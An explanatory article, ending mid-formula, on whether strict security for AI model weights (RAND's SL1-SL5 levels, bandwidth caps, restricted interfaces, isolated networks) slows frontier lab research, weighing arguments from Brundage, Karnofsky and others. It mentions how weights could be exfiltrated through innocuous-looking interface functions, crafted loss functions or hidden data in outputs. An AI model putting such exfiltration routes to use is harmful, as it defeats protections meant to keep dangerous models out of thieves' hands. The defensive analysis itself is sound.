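# Slowed research as a cost of strict AI model weight security

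## What strict weight security asks of researchers

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The weights of the most capable models, known as frontier models, fill terabytes of storage. The companies that train these models, usually called labs, guard the weights against theft. The strictest security measures also hinder the people who work with the weights. Fewer staff may access them, some actions need a second person's approval, fewer copies are available, and part of the work moves onto networks isolated from the outside world.

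Many people close to the labs believe that slower research, more than expense, keeps labs from adopting strict security. Others think good design avoids most of the slowdown, and some think the slowdown is real and worth accepting. No frontier lab appears to have published a measurement of how much strict security slows its research, so the debate relies on estimates, comparisons with other fields and indirect evidence.

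### Why a stolen copy matters

Training is the expensive part of making a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of using a finished model at under half a cent for about 750 words. These prices are for 2023 models, but the gap between them explains the appeal of theft. A thief who has the weights skips the data collection, the training run and most of the engineering, but still needs hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of the network), which the weights themselves may reveal.

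The thief also gets the model without supervision. A lab can watch how customers use its model, block dangerous requests and close accounts, and none of that reaches a stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares stolen weights with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose. The risks are similar, but closed models are on average more capable, and a thief has no reputation or legal standing to protect. The same report knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. (A leak need not involve a break-in, which may explain the difference.)

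### Five levels and five attackers

Nearly everyone in this debate uses the security scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It described five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL4 also does everything that SL1 to SL3 require.

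| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation | What changes for people who work with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Only relevant groups have access, and the system logs it |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops; the whole development team keeps its access |
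| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money and far more access | Staff reach the weights through a restricted interface, cannot copy them, and need a second approval for sensitive changes |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Weights sit in physically separate systems, and hardware limits how fast data can leave |
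| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights sit in a fully isolated network or in sealed special hardware, and nobody works with them alone |

RAND describes SL5, its highest security level, more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was impossible to reach with existing products. It also presented the measures at each level as a benchmark for comparison, not as a pass-or-fail standard.

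The big change for researchers comes between SL2 and SL3. At SL2, a lab defends only against outsiders, and a researcher may still copy the weights to another server inside the company. At SL3, the lab must also be able to stop insiders, including researchers, and hackers who have taken over a researcher's laptop. To do this, it has to restrict its staff's access to the weights.

Most labs seem to be near this line, though they do not publish their security levels. Lisa Thiergart, who leads work on a standard for SL5, estimated in the talk *Security* that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the companies at roughly SL3. If these outside estimates are right, labs have begun to take on the burdens of SL3 but have yet to face most of the heavier burdens of SL4 and SL5.

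### One research iteration, with the measures added

In one research iteration, an AI researcher has an idea, writes code to test it, runs the experiment, evaluates the result and chooses what to try next. For example, a researcher might notice that the lab's newest model stops too early on long proofs, and suspect a fault in its fine-tuning (a late stage of training on narrower data).

Researchers face access restrictions before they start any work. At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code against the weights, with a limit on what they take out. At most 50 could work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. These permissions would expire unless renewed. A researcher without any of them could still prompt the model, but to study its internals they must show a concrete need and wait, or ask a colleague who has access.

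Strict weight security asks researchers to work through a restricted interface, which lets people use the model without being able to copy its weights. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests an interface with only two operations, one that passes data forward through the model and one that passes error signals back. Much existing software, including popular tools for debugging and for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), reads the full weights and won't work with such an interface, so someone has to rebuild those tools or researchers have to do without them.

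If an experiment needs a change to code that can reach the weights, at least two people must approve the change. Security staff also review sensitive actions in advance, which RAND concedes "may introduce a significant delay". At SL4, a change to the interface code must wait at least 24 hours so that several people have time to notice if it is malicious. An experiment that uses only interfaces the security team has already certified should avoid most of these requirements, so the range of certified interfaces matters a good deal.

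Under SL2, the researcher could have put a spare copy of the weights on a free server for the run. Under SL3, the lab keeps the weights in a few central places, perhaps one for training, one for research and one for serving customers, and staff cannot add another. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve any new full copy. The researcher will usually share the research copy and wait if others are using it.

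Isolated environments constrain an evaluation most when researchers need to take the results out. A few pages of text fit easily within any limit, but a full record of the model's internal activity may not. One of RAND's SL3 options gives each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte of output a month. Another is a room with no outside connections, where researchers can run any code and read as much output as they like, so long as no storage device enters or leaves. Anyone who wants to study the results closely must then do so in the room. At SL5 this kind of isolation becomes normal for training and for much research. Under the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), for instance, weights are kept in "weight enclaves" that run only tested and signed code.

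Strict weight security delays the researcher's next idea only indirectly. The researcher reaches this step later, perhaps knowing less than they otherwise would have, and faces the same burdens in the next round of research.

How much these controls slow a lab depends on how many of its iterations involve frontier weights. RAND's controls for the research environment cover work on large trained models, such as fine-tuning, but not research on smaller ones. Researchers can therefore test an idea on a small model without going through the weight controls until it is ready for the large one, while fine-tuning and interpretability work on the newest model is subject to them every time.

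### Delay, output and progress

People who argue about how much security slows research often mean different things. Some mean the delay to a single task, such as a day spent waiting for an approval. Others mean a drop in the number of experiments a researcher or lab finishes per week, or in the rate at which AI models improve. Here "slowdown" means a drop in that rate of improvement, so a 20% slowdown is 20% less progress in the same time.

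A long delay may reduce output only slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that an iteration takes four working days and a new approval rule adds a fifth. A researcher who runs one experiment at a time drops from 1.25 experiments a week to one, a fall of 20%. A researcher who can work on a second experiment during the wait may lose almost no weekly output, although each experiment still finishes a day late. If the job would have spent that day queueing for computers anyway, the approval adds no delay. The loss is greatest when each experiment depends on the result of the last, because the researcher then has nothing useful to do while waiting.

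The number of experiments a lab runs is also only loosely related to how much progress it makes. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has made a related argument about AI tools that speed up coding. If the other parts of research are a strict bottleneck, output can grow only so much, however fast the coding gets. A commenter on the piece calculated that if non-coding work starts out taking half the time, output can at most double. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling. The same reasoning applies to delays. If computing power is what limits a lab, a slower approval somewhere else may have almost no effect on progress. But if the lab is limited by the attention of a few senior researchers, and the new rules take up some of it, that directly reduces progress.

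*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a theoretical model of labs racing one another in which progress slows by much less than research effort. In its calibration, cutting the share that goes to research from 50 to 25 percent delays the AI that the labs are racing to build from 18 months away to 22.1, so the average pace falls by a bit under a fifth. If pace were proportional to research effort, the wait would be 36 months. The model's inputs are assumed, and a security rule is different from a cut in research effort. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt that progress will halve just because experiments take twice as long.

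### Weights and algorithmic insights

Labs' algorithmic insights need different protection from their model weights. These insights are the methods and know-how behind a model, such as a better architecture, a cheaper way to train, or a trick for getting more out of a finished model. RAND left them out of its 2024 report but covered them in July 2026 in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which builds a matching scale of five levels against the same five classes of attacker.

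Model weights differ from research insights mainly in size. Weights are so large that a lab can keep them in a few places and cap the flow of data out, so that a thief would need months or years to copy them out. An insight may fit into a few lines of code or a phone call, so a cap on bandwidth can't contain it, and it also exists in documents, chat messages and the heads of everyone who uses it. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a thief needs computers and engineers to apply an insight but can then use it in every later model.

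Because a lab cannot lock insights in one place, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base their scheme on compartmentalization, in which each person sees only the information their work needs. They expect the conflict between security and productivity at the upper levels to be "more acute than for weight security" because compartmentalization changes whom researchers may talk to and about what, while a restricted interface to the weights changes how they handle one very large file.

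The burden climbs steeply with the level:

- **Levels 1 and 2** add little. They consist of encryption, basic access rules, training and an informal habit of sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. Many labs probably do most of this already.
- **Level 3** brings constraints that staff will notice. Documents carry sensitivity labels, formal compartments have lists of who may enter, personal devices and removable storage are out, and software watches for unusual behaviour by employees. The report compares this with what security-conscious defence contractors already live with.
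- **Levels 4 and 5** reshape the organization. At level 4, AI coding assistants must run locally, remote work happens only from approved fixed places, and the lab reviews publications and restricts foreign travel. At level 5 remote work on the protected insights ends, the lab may need living quarters on site, and nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments.

That last rule is awkward for AI research, as the report acknowledges, because good ideas often come from people who combine work from several areas.

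The 2024 report had already warned that SL4 takes "significantly more compromises on productivity" than the levels below it. The newer report is more useful here because it identifies the level at which the burden starts to show. However, it still relies on judgements, mostly from security specialists. The list of expertise for the 20 workshop participants shows one person in AI research and one in AI safety. Participants rated attacks and defences, but nobody measured how much time researchers lost. The experts also disagreed about whether the protection at the upper levels justifies the disruption.

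A lab can aim for different security levels for its weights and its research insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, which would spare researchers most of the rules about conversation and travel. Labs have less freedom to separate the two at the highest level, SL5. The SL5 draft, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 so that labs could start the slow work on buildings and hardware, also protects research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable models. Its main use case is a lab close to fully automating its own AI research, whose research process is what a rival state would most want to steal or sabotage. Some of the building requirements still depend on whether a lab is concerned only about weights and keys or also about its methods. But a lab that follows the draft as written takes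 on much of the burden of insight security as well as that of weight security.

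## The case that lost speed is the main barrier

Much of what strict security requires can be bought, and the leading labs have plenty of money. People who think speed is the real obstacle argue roughly as follows:

1. Strict security slows research.
2. The leading labs are only a few months apart.
3. A lab that slows down alone loses its lead, and perhaps some of its researchers.
4. So no lab will adopt strict security alone, however large its budget.

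The blog ailabwatch, which follows the labs' safety practices, briefly applies this reasoning to SL5 and concludes that strong security requires coordination between companies. By its own account, its view of the costs rests on impressions from conversations with security people. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, gave a fuller version of the argument in 2025 in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. The essay uses "security doomers" to mean people who think labs can't protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or could do so only by slowing research so much that securing them wouldn't be worth the effort. Brundage considers this view reasonable and sets out the case for it at length, but then rejects it.

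### From slower work to a lost lead

A lab must spend money on staff, hardware and software for security, but Brundage thinks the slower work is a bigger burden. If fewer employees can access the weights, some employees will find it harder to contribute. If a lab divides up information about its models and algorithms, fewer people look at each research problem. Staff already get annoyed when a company asks them to use a work phone or two-factor authentication, and a ban on electronics in the office would annoy them much more.

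A member of Apollo Research, an organization that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, gives a longer list of obstacles in *Implications of the AI Security Gap*. Besides waiting for approvals and going without some experiments, researchers would have to get their workspaces unlocked after false alarms. They would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and see fewer results from other teams, and the culture that made the company fast would suffer. The post predicts that research would slow "a lot" but doesn't give a number.

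How much a slowdown matters depends on how close the competition is. In 2025 Brundage judged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main contest, over large language models. Suppose a lab is three months ahead of a rival that has been progressing at the same pace, and the lab now slows down while the rival does not. The rival catches up after a time equal to the lead divided by the slowdown, which is six months at a 50% slowdown, 15 months at 20%, and 30 months at 10%. The lab would start losing customers before its lead was gone, but a small slowdown would still leave it a good deal of time to respond.

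The 50% figure in this debate comes from Brundage, who writes that a measure with that effect would be "simply untenable" for a company. The figure is hypothetical, and he introduces it with "say". He adds that most security measures have a much smaller effect, though adopting all of them at once would be quite disruptive. Companies therefore tighten security bit by bit, as much as they think they can tolerate, and he expects them to stop before their security could keep out the most capable states.

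The same essay treats an exodus of researchers as equally untenable. Researchers who dislike the new rules can join a competitor or leave the country, taking what they know with them, so the lab slows down while its rival speeds up. Some traditional security rules would force people out directly. Many staff who are critical to American labs are not US citizens, so a lab could not simply require everyone to hold a government security clearance. Thiergart raised the same problem in the talk *Security*, and added that clearances take too long and that frontier engineers don't want to move to the desert beside a data centre. Brundage calls the costs of rules like these "potentially infinite", because the rules could destroy the advantage they are supposed to protect.

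A lab also has a weak commercial reason to protect itself against states, because it bears the whole slowdown and gets only part of the benefit. A serious breach could ruin its reputation and slow it down far more than any security rule, but as Brundage points out, the public may never learn of a theft. In that case the harm falls on users and national security rather than the company. SL5 is also meant to stop theft by foreign states, while the competitor a lab worries about from month to month is often another American company.

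### What lab staff said in 2026

The closest thing to a figure for the delay from inside a lab came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage risks from its models. People generally understood the old version to require protection against state-backed theft once models reached certain capabilities, and the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new version, explained the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He saw no plausible way to achieve that protection in time except by pausing AI development, "potentially for years", or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. He thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to do this alone, because some companies not far behind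 would see a pause as an opportunity.

Karnofsky's predicted pause is mostly the wait while a lab builds protection that doesn't exist yet, whereas Brundage's 50% slowdown is the effect on research once the protection is in place. A pause is a 100% slowdown while it lasts, but a lab that started building early could shorten it, perhaps to nothing, and would still face the slowdown Brundage describes. The old requirement may also have included stopping state-backed users from getting around the model's safeguards, so weight security may account for only part of the predicted pause.

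Karnofsky was defending a decision he had helped to make, at a company that benefits from not slowing down, so his post is better evidence of how a lab weighs the cost than of how large the cost is. Anthropic's official reasoning is similar to his. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic mainly justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. The company argued that if it slowed down to put protections in place and others did not, it would fall behind, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

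Anthropic's other justification, according to GovAI, was that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher capability threshold, because doing so would have triggered very burdensome protections or even a pause. This is some of the best evidence that the prospect of losing speed affects behaviour, since the problem arose in running an actual policy. However, the evidence covers safeguards of every kind and can't show how much of the problem came from protecting weights.

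Anthropic may have directly measured how much isolated networks slow its work. In May 2026 it wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that early discussions had left it sceptical that such networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to test "what productivity cost they'll incur". The update does not give a figure.

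### Hiding ideas and guarding weights

Many of the most alarming examples in this argument concern algorithmic insights. The clearest is from the May 2025 talk *Security*, in which Thiergart said that the extreme compartmentalization typical of government programmes "would incur prohibitive productivity costs" in the AI industry. Thiergart is well placed to judge, as co-leader of a group of about 40 people from across the industry trying to make SL5 possible. But compartmentalization mainly protects ideas. A lab can keep its weights in a guarded data centre and still let researchers discuss why a training run failed.

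Thiergart concluded in the talk that labs should adapt government methods where possible and invent new ones where necessary, not that they should give up on SL5. The draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published a year later accordingly calls for "productivity-optimised" security standards.

The same confusion affects other examples. Brundage's worry about fewer people looking at each problem is about ideas, and so are two items in *Implications of the AI Security Gap* (fewer colleagues to consult and fewer results from other teams). Brundage himself suspects that protecting a large share of a lab's algorithmic secrets would be too burdensome, but he thinks labs can protect weights, because almost no use of a model, even by the lab's own researchers, requires direct access to them.

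The claim that strict security slows research has support when the security covers research insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts who stressed the need to protect insights strongly, and so had little reason to exaggerate the downsides, generally did not dispute that those downsides were major. There is no comparable evidence for security that covers only model weights.

Part of the argument still holds when only the weights need protecting. A lab can't give many people wide access to its newest model, or let them experiment on it freely, without raising the risk of theft. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* suggests that this may hurt safety research more than other research, since much of it involves testing how the most capable model available responds. The post also predicts that strict security will limit how far researchers can use the newest models as assistants,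 which matters more as the assistants improve. Anthropic now thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. A lab that kept such systems from its own researchers would lose far more than it would have a few years ago.

Isolation is the other large burden that remains. One former security professional, commenting in an online discussion of RAND's levels, thought the isolation requirement alone would keep labs from adopting SL5, and that the supplier rules would too. The commenter agreed that a lab would need these measures to reach SL5, but said that in their experience, organizations ask for a very high level of assurance, hear what it requires, refuse, and adopt a much weaker substitute. This is one person's account of other workplaces, and it doesn't establish that speed was the reason for the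 refusals. Still, it concerns the measures that matter most for weights, and Anthropic's early scepticism about isolated networks is consistent with it.

The argument is weaker for weights than it first appears, but it still has some force, and how much depends on the security level. At SL3, a lab can protect its weights without restricting most conversations. At SL5, the draft standard also covers research, so hiding ideas would slow the lab's work.

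### If rivals tighten too

The argument also assumes that the other labs carry on at full speed. If the lab with the three-month lead and its rival both slow down by 20%, the rival never catches up, and the lead grows to 3.75 months because the rival takes longer to cover the same ground. A lab's competitive position depends on how much more it slows down than its rivals do, and that difference may be close to zero if everyone adopts the same measures.

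Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this point in 2024. In Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, he calls the problem a tragedy of the commons, a situation in which each party does what suits it and all end up worse off. Measures that slow a lab by 10% might hurt it in competition with other labs, yet he thinks the United States would clearly be better off if every lab accepted them. (The 10% is an illustration, like Brundage's 50%.)

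Labs have written the same logic into their policies. In clauses that ailabwatch collected from the versions in force in 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protections may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent measures. OpenAI reserved a similar right, on conditions that included staying more protective than that competitor. These clauses support the view that competition holds security back, and they suggest that a lab might accept considerably more security if it were confident its rivals had too.

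That confidence is hard to get. A company can't simply demonstrate its security level to outsiders, so ailabwatch expects each lab to worry that the others are cutting corners. A law with inspections could help, but in Karnofsky's experience, people in policy discussions care enormously about which safety practices are feasible without unduly hurting the industry's progress. Rules that bound only American labs would leave Chinese labs free to continue at full speed, so the worry would shift from companies falling behind to countries falling behind.

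A lab that adopts strong security before its rivals might become the US government's preferred partner, which ailabwatch gives as the one exception to its claim that acting alone makes a company less competitive. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* advises labs to build secure infrastructure early for this reason, on the theory that the government will eventually restrict frontier development to a company it trusts. A lab would have to be quite sure of that theory to act on it, since it would lose speed now and the government might never choose a partner.

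## The case that good design keeps most of the speed

People who think a lab can protect its weights without losing much speed start from a difference in size. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, while its answer to a question fills a few kilobytes. A researcher studying how a model handles long proofs needs the model's answers, which can travel over a connection far too slow to carry the weights. So a lab can let researchers use the model freely while making its weights hard to copy.

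RAND focused on weights in 2024 partly because copy-resistant interfaces could cover most uses, and Brundage is optimistic for the same reason. He pictures the weights in a deep vault, with "good" traffic passing in and out through well-understood channels. These channels might accept only certain kinds of query and response, up to a daily limit, and anything else would trigger a careful review.

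His model for this is the private keys of root certificate authorities, the organizations whose keys underpin secure connections on the web. Billions of people rely on those keys, a thief could make a fortune with them, and hardly anyone handles them. The comparison makes the argument look a little stronger than it is, because a signing key does one fixed job for years, whereas a lab keeps changing its weights and pays researchers to find new uses for them.

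Brundage also expects good security to become less burdensome. Single sign-on, which gives staff one login for all their work tools, made companies safer and their employees' lives easier. He wants governments and philanthropists to fund research on confidential computing (hardware that isolates data even from the machine's operator) and open-source software that shows labs how to let staff prompt and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. IFP, an American think tank, has published a similar proposal for a national sprint towards SL5, and in August 2026 it recommended prototyping guidelines for weight security in a government facility. Shared work like this would spare each lab from solving every problem alone. Brundage grants that very good security will probably always impose some burden, and thinks nobody will know how far it can be reduced until people try.

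### What fits through a narrow channel

The main tool here is an outbound bandwidth limit, which caps how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. Labs don't publish their limits, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and can leave only through a connection that carries 1 megabit a second, which is slow even for a home. A thief who took over the entire connection would need about 185 days to copy the weights.

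The same channel can carry about 31,000 tokens of text a second. Tokens are the units in which language models read and write, each about three-quarters of an English word and roughly 4 bytes as plain text. A thousand researchers reading the model's output at full speed would use less than a quarter of the channel's capacity. AI agents process text much faster than people do, and about 300 of them would fill the channel if each sent out 100 tokens a second.

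Researchers who study a model's internals would reach the limit immediately. Each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token of text. If a vector has 10,000 numbers of two bytes each, the channel can carry only about six vectors per second. Exporting one layer's vectors for a 750-word document would take under three minutes. Exporting the vectors from all 100 layers of a 100-layer model would take about four and a half hours, and a serious study might need thousands of documents.

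A limit of 1 megabit a second is also looser than the limits RAND suggests. At SL4, RAND would let data equal to no more than about 5 percent of the weights' size leave each year, across all connections. At SL5, it would let no more than 50 gigabytes a month leave the isolated network. RAND also warns that a thief may not need the whole file, because a copy that stores each weight in only 4 bits still works decently, and part of a model might be dangerous on its own. It therefore advises labs to assume that the weights are effectively a tenth of their stored size or less, which would cut the 185 days to less than three weeks.

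| Limit, for a 2-terabyte model | Time to copy all of it | Time to copy a tenth | Average text flow | Average flow of activation vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second (illustration) | 185 days | 19 days | 31,000 tokens a second | 6 a second |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND, SL5) | 3.3 years | 4 months | 4,800 tokens a second | 1 a second |
| 5% of the weights a year (RAND, SL4) | 20 years | 2 years | 800 tokens a second | 10 a minute |

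The SL5 limit looks looser than the SL4 one for a model of this size, but at SL5 several people must review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network, so researchers couldn't send data out continuously. If a lab applied the 5 percent to the discounted size of the weights, the SL4 limit would fall to about 80 tokens a second, enough for a handful of people to chat with the model. The claim that a limit barely affects text-based work is true at 1 megabit a second but false at the strictest limits, unless the lab finds a way to send text in fewer bits.

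Compression could probably let a lab tighten its limit on outgoing data without reducing the flow of text. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, a paper with two co-authors from Anthropic, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used small language models to compress text written by larger ones. The sender and the receiver run the same small model, which predicts each next token, and more predictable tokens take fewer bits to send. With small models adapted to the topic of the conversation, chat text shrank to about a tenth of its size with no loss of information. In the example, a lab could then cut the limit to a tenth and still send as much text, while copying the full weights would take five years. Weights are generally harder to compress than text, so compression helps a thief less. The two copies of the small model must behave identically, however, and tiny numerical differences between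 machines can garble a whole message.

The same paper also tests a much more extreme design, in which the stronger model sends out only yes-or-no answers and a weaker model outside writes the full response. On three hard benchmarks, ten such answers let the weaker model solve 7 to 38 percent of the problems that only the stronger model had solved before. However, the weaker model did about as well on most tests when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain came from checking its work. The stronger model also had access to the correct solutions when it answered, which it wouldn't have in research. The design might suit some customers one day, but researchers would lose most of what they wanted from the stronger model.

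When a model serves the public, its weights are harder to protect with a cap on data transfers alone, because providers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day through their data centers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and proposes also checking the model's outputs for hidden data.

### Bandwidth limits in use

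Anthropic has described using bandwidth limits. In May 2025 it launched Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which included more than 100 security controls. Most followed practices that other security-conscious organizations already used, but the bandwidth limits were the exception. Anthropic called them "preliminary" and expected to lower them over time until even an attacker inside its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed.

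Anthropic wrote in its report on the protections that the limits had forced staff to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and how, which helped them detect and respond to attacks. The company also saw the limits as preparation for moving its weights onto air-gapped networks, if that eventually became necessary. It didn't report the size of the limits or what researchers thought of working under them.

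Its only comment on speed is about a different measure, tighter rules for changing code in sensitive repositories, with extra reviews for some changes. Anthropic said these rules added protection "without significantly reducing engineering velocity". Claude helped to review routine changes, which saved some time. This slightly supports the case for good design, and AI reviewers have improved a lot since. But Anthropic was describing its own work, without measurements to support the claim, and was still trying to reduce exceptions to its controls, so some work may not have been subject to the new rules.

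The protections were also aimed at weaker attackers than SL4 and SL5 are. They excluded both states that specifically target the company and insiders who can access systems that process the weights. If Anthropic's researchers hardly noticed the limits in 2025, one reason may be that the limits were still high.

### Approved interfaces and new research

A restricted interface is safe because it permits only a short list of known operations, but research often involves trying operations that nobody has thought of before. Some of these are dangerous in ways that are hard to see. RAND gives the example of a function that reads a single weight, which looks harmless but can be run repeatedly to copy the whole file. Its other example is a function that lets researchers supply their own loss function, a formula that measures how wrong the model's output is. AI researchers routinely try new loss functions,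 but an engineer can design one to reveal the weights.

How much security review slows research depends on how often researchers need new functions. A team that uses the same ten functions for six months waits for one review and then works normally. A team that needs a new function every week and waits three days for each review would spend much of its time waiting unless it had other work to do. Research that needs the weights themselves, such as some interpretability work, is more likely to need frequent reviews.

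RAND's other SL3 options, capped output and the isolated room, let researchers run any code, but they lose plentiful output with the first and a normal desk with the second. One capped connection that RAND describes carries only 400 kilobytes an hour, or 20 activation vectors at the sizes used earlier. A lab could offer all the SL3 options and let researchers pick the one that restricts their work least. That would help a good deal, though each option still gives up free choice of code, plentiful output or a normal desk.

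Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways around the output limit in their draft standard for SL5. Tools that need a lot of data can run inside the weight enclave, next to the model, so that their data never crosses the boundary. The lab can also send less data out by combining results or by leaving out the model's reasoning. A capable model inside could write a high-level plan for an experiment and leave a weaker model outside to carry it out. These ideas are sensible, but code must be tested and signed before it can run in the enclave, so a researcher who moves a tool inside avoids the data limit but faces new limits on changing the tool's code. Researchers may also need the model's reasoning to understand why it failed.

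Limiting output relies on the weights being much larger than the outputs people need, as the draft acknowledges. If much smaller models became dangerous enough to protect, a thief could copy one through a channel that would take years to leak a frontier model, and RAND thinks the approach might then become unworkable.

Labs also need engineers to build the interfaces. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict SL4 review, because they depend on so much outside code, and expects securing or replacing them to take "a very significant effort". It suggests a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of staff, whichever is larger, at SL3, and about 100 people at SL4. In 2025, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security and related roles. A rich lab can hire more engineers, but few are likely to understand both large training systems and the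 methods of state hackers, and the lab will want some of the same people to keep its training runs going.

Much of this work is one-off, and Brundage's shared software would reduce it. He accepts that each lab will still need to build some of its own, because labs use different hardware and software. Labs also have to repeat the work whenever researchers change the model's design enough that the old interface no longer fits.

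RAND's own advice for SL4 is a reason to be careful with the claim that good design keeps most of the speed. RAND recommends that the security team be able to veto network and product decisions, and that the lab consistently put security ahead of speed and flexibility. A lab wouldn't need to set that priority if good design had removed the conflict between security and speed.

Secure design is most advanced for models that are no longer being changed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities that only run finished models, and concludes that developers could build them today with proven technology. Two years earlier, RAND had thought SL5 was out of reach with existing products. But the facilities have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, and the report recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.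 They would be hard to use for AI research, because researchers need to change the software they work with.

### Preparing SL5 and activating it later

A lab could also put off the daily burden of SL5 until it needs the protection, and its researchers could work much as before until then. The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft standard, wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

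The plan depends on starting the slow parts early. A lab can write new access rules in weeks, but a shielded building takes longer, and security features in AI chips take longer still. Thiergart and colleagues note that these features take years to develop, and that a lab has to press the manufacturer for them while the chip is still being designed. The first version of the draft therefore leaves many other controls for later.

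The six months are a goal, and the group has given different figures elsewhere. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months, while the institute's staff profile *Lisa Thiergart* gives one to three. The differences matter to a lab that leads its rivals by about three months.

The plan could remove most of the pause that Karnofsky feared, but not the slowdown that follows activation. The draft is mainly meant for a lab close to fully automating its own research, and such a lab could lose more progress with each month of delay than it would have at any earlier time.

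Moving into the new system could be disruptive too. Within a few months, a lab would have to transfer its training and much of its research to an isolated network, with tools that most of its researchers had never used. Running a few real projects there first could make the move easier by showing which tools break. Researchers on those projects would face the daily burden of the new system earlier, but that seems worthwhile if it reveals problems before the whole lab depends on the system.

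Trials of this kind may be coming. The SL5 Task Force plans to build a prototype SL5 data center with frontier labs and is looking for people to work on the air gap and on "benchmarking researcher productivity", according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a 2026 page from the research training programme MATS. A result from that work would be more informative than most of the estimates in this debate, especially if the researchers in the trial could change their experiments as they normally do.

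A lab that waits to activate SL5 also has to decide about six months before it has a model that a state would make a top priority to steal, because activation doesn't protect weights that a thief has already copied. Labs don't always know that far ahead what their next model will be able to do, and a lab that is unsure will be tempted to wait for one more result before slowing its researchers down.

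## The case that the slowdown is worth accepting

Some people expect strict security to slow research a great deal and would adopt it anyway. Both they and their critics took part in a study of algorithmic insights by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who held a workshop with ten experts in May 2025, collected written assessments from ten more, and conducted eight interviews. Measures likely to hurt productivity and collaboration were "highly controversial", but both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that strong security would have large drawbacks. They disagreed about whether the benefit outweighed the drawbacks for a particular organization.

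A better measurement of the slowdown would therefore not settle the dispute, which also depends on how much an organization would lose through theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to estimate that loss. Their experts' views also varied by professional background. Some people from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most people from intelligence considered such measures essential against states. Former intelligence staff may favor these measures because they know more about what states can do, or because they are used to working in such rooms.

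*Implications of the AI Security Gap* has the longest list of ways that security would obstruct researchers, but it is also the most accepting of them. It calls them "a minimal price to pay" for a company whose technology might cause extreme harm. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner also argues for accepting a slowdown. He would rather America moved at 90 percent of its speed and kept that progress as an advantage over other countries than had no advantage because everything had been stolen. In *Why Security Comes First*, Brundage accepts some delays and costs because he expects better security to help preserve America's lead and make AI easier to govern.

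### When a slowdown pays for itself

Aschenbrenner's comparison assumes that theft is certain without strict security and impossible with it. A simple calculation shows what happens in between. A slowdown *s* that lasts *T* months costs a lab *s* × *T* months of its lead over a rival that keeps its speed. Suppose theft would erase a lead of *L* months, and security lowers the probability of theft by *d*. On average, the security then saves *d* × *L* months of lead, so it is worth having when

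*d* × *L* > *s* × *T*

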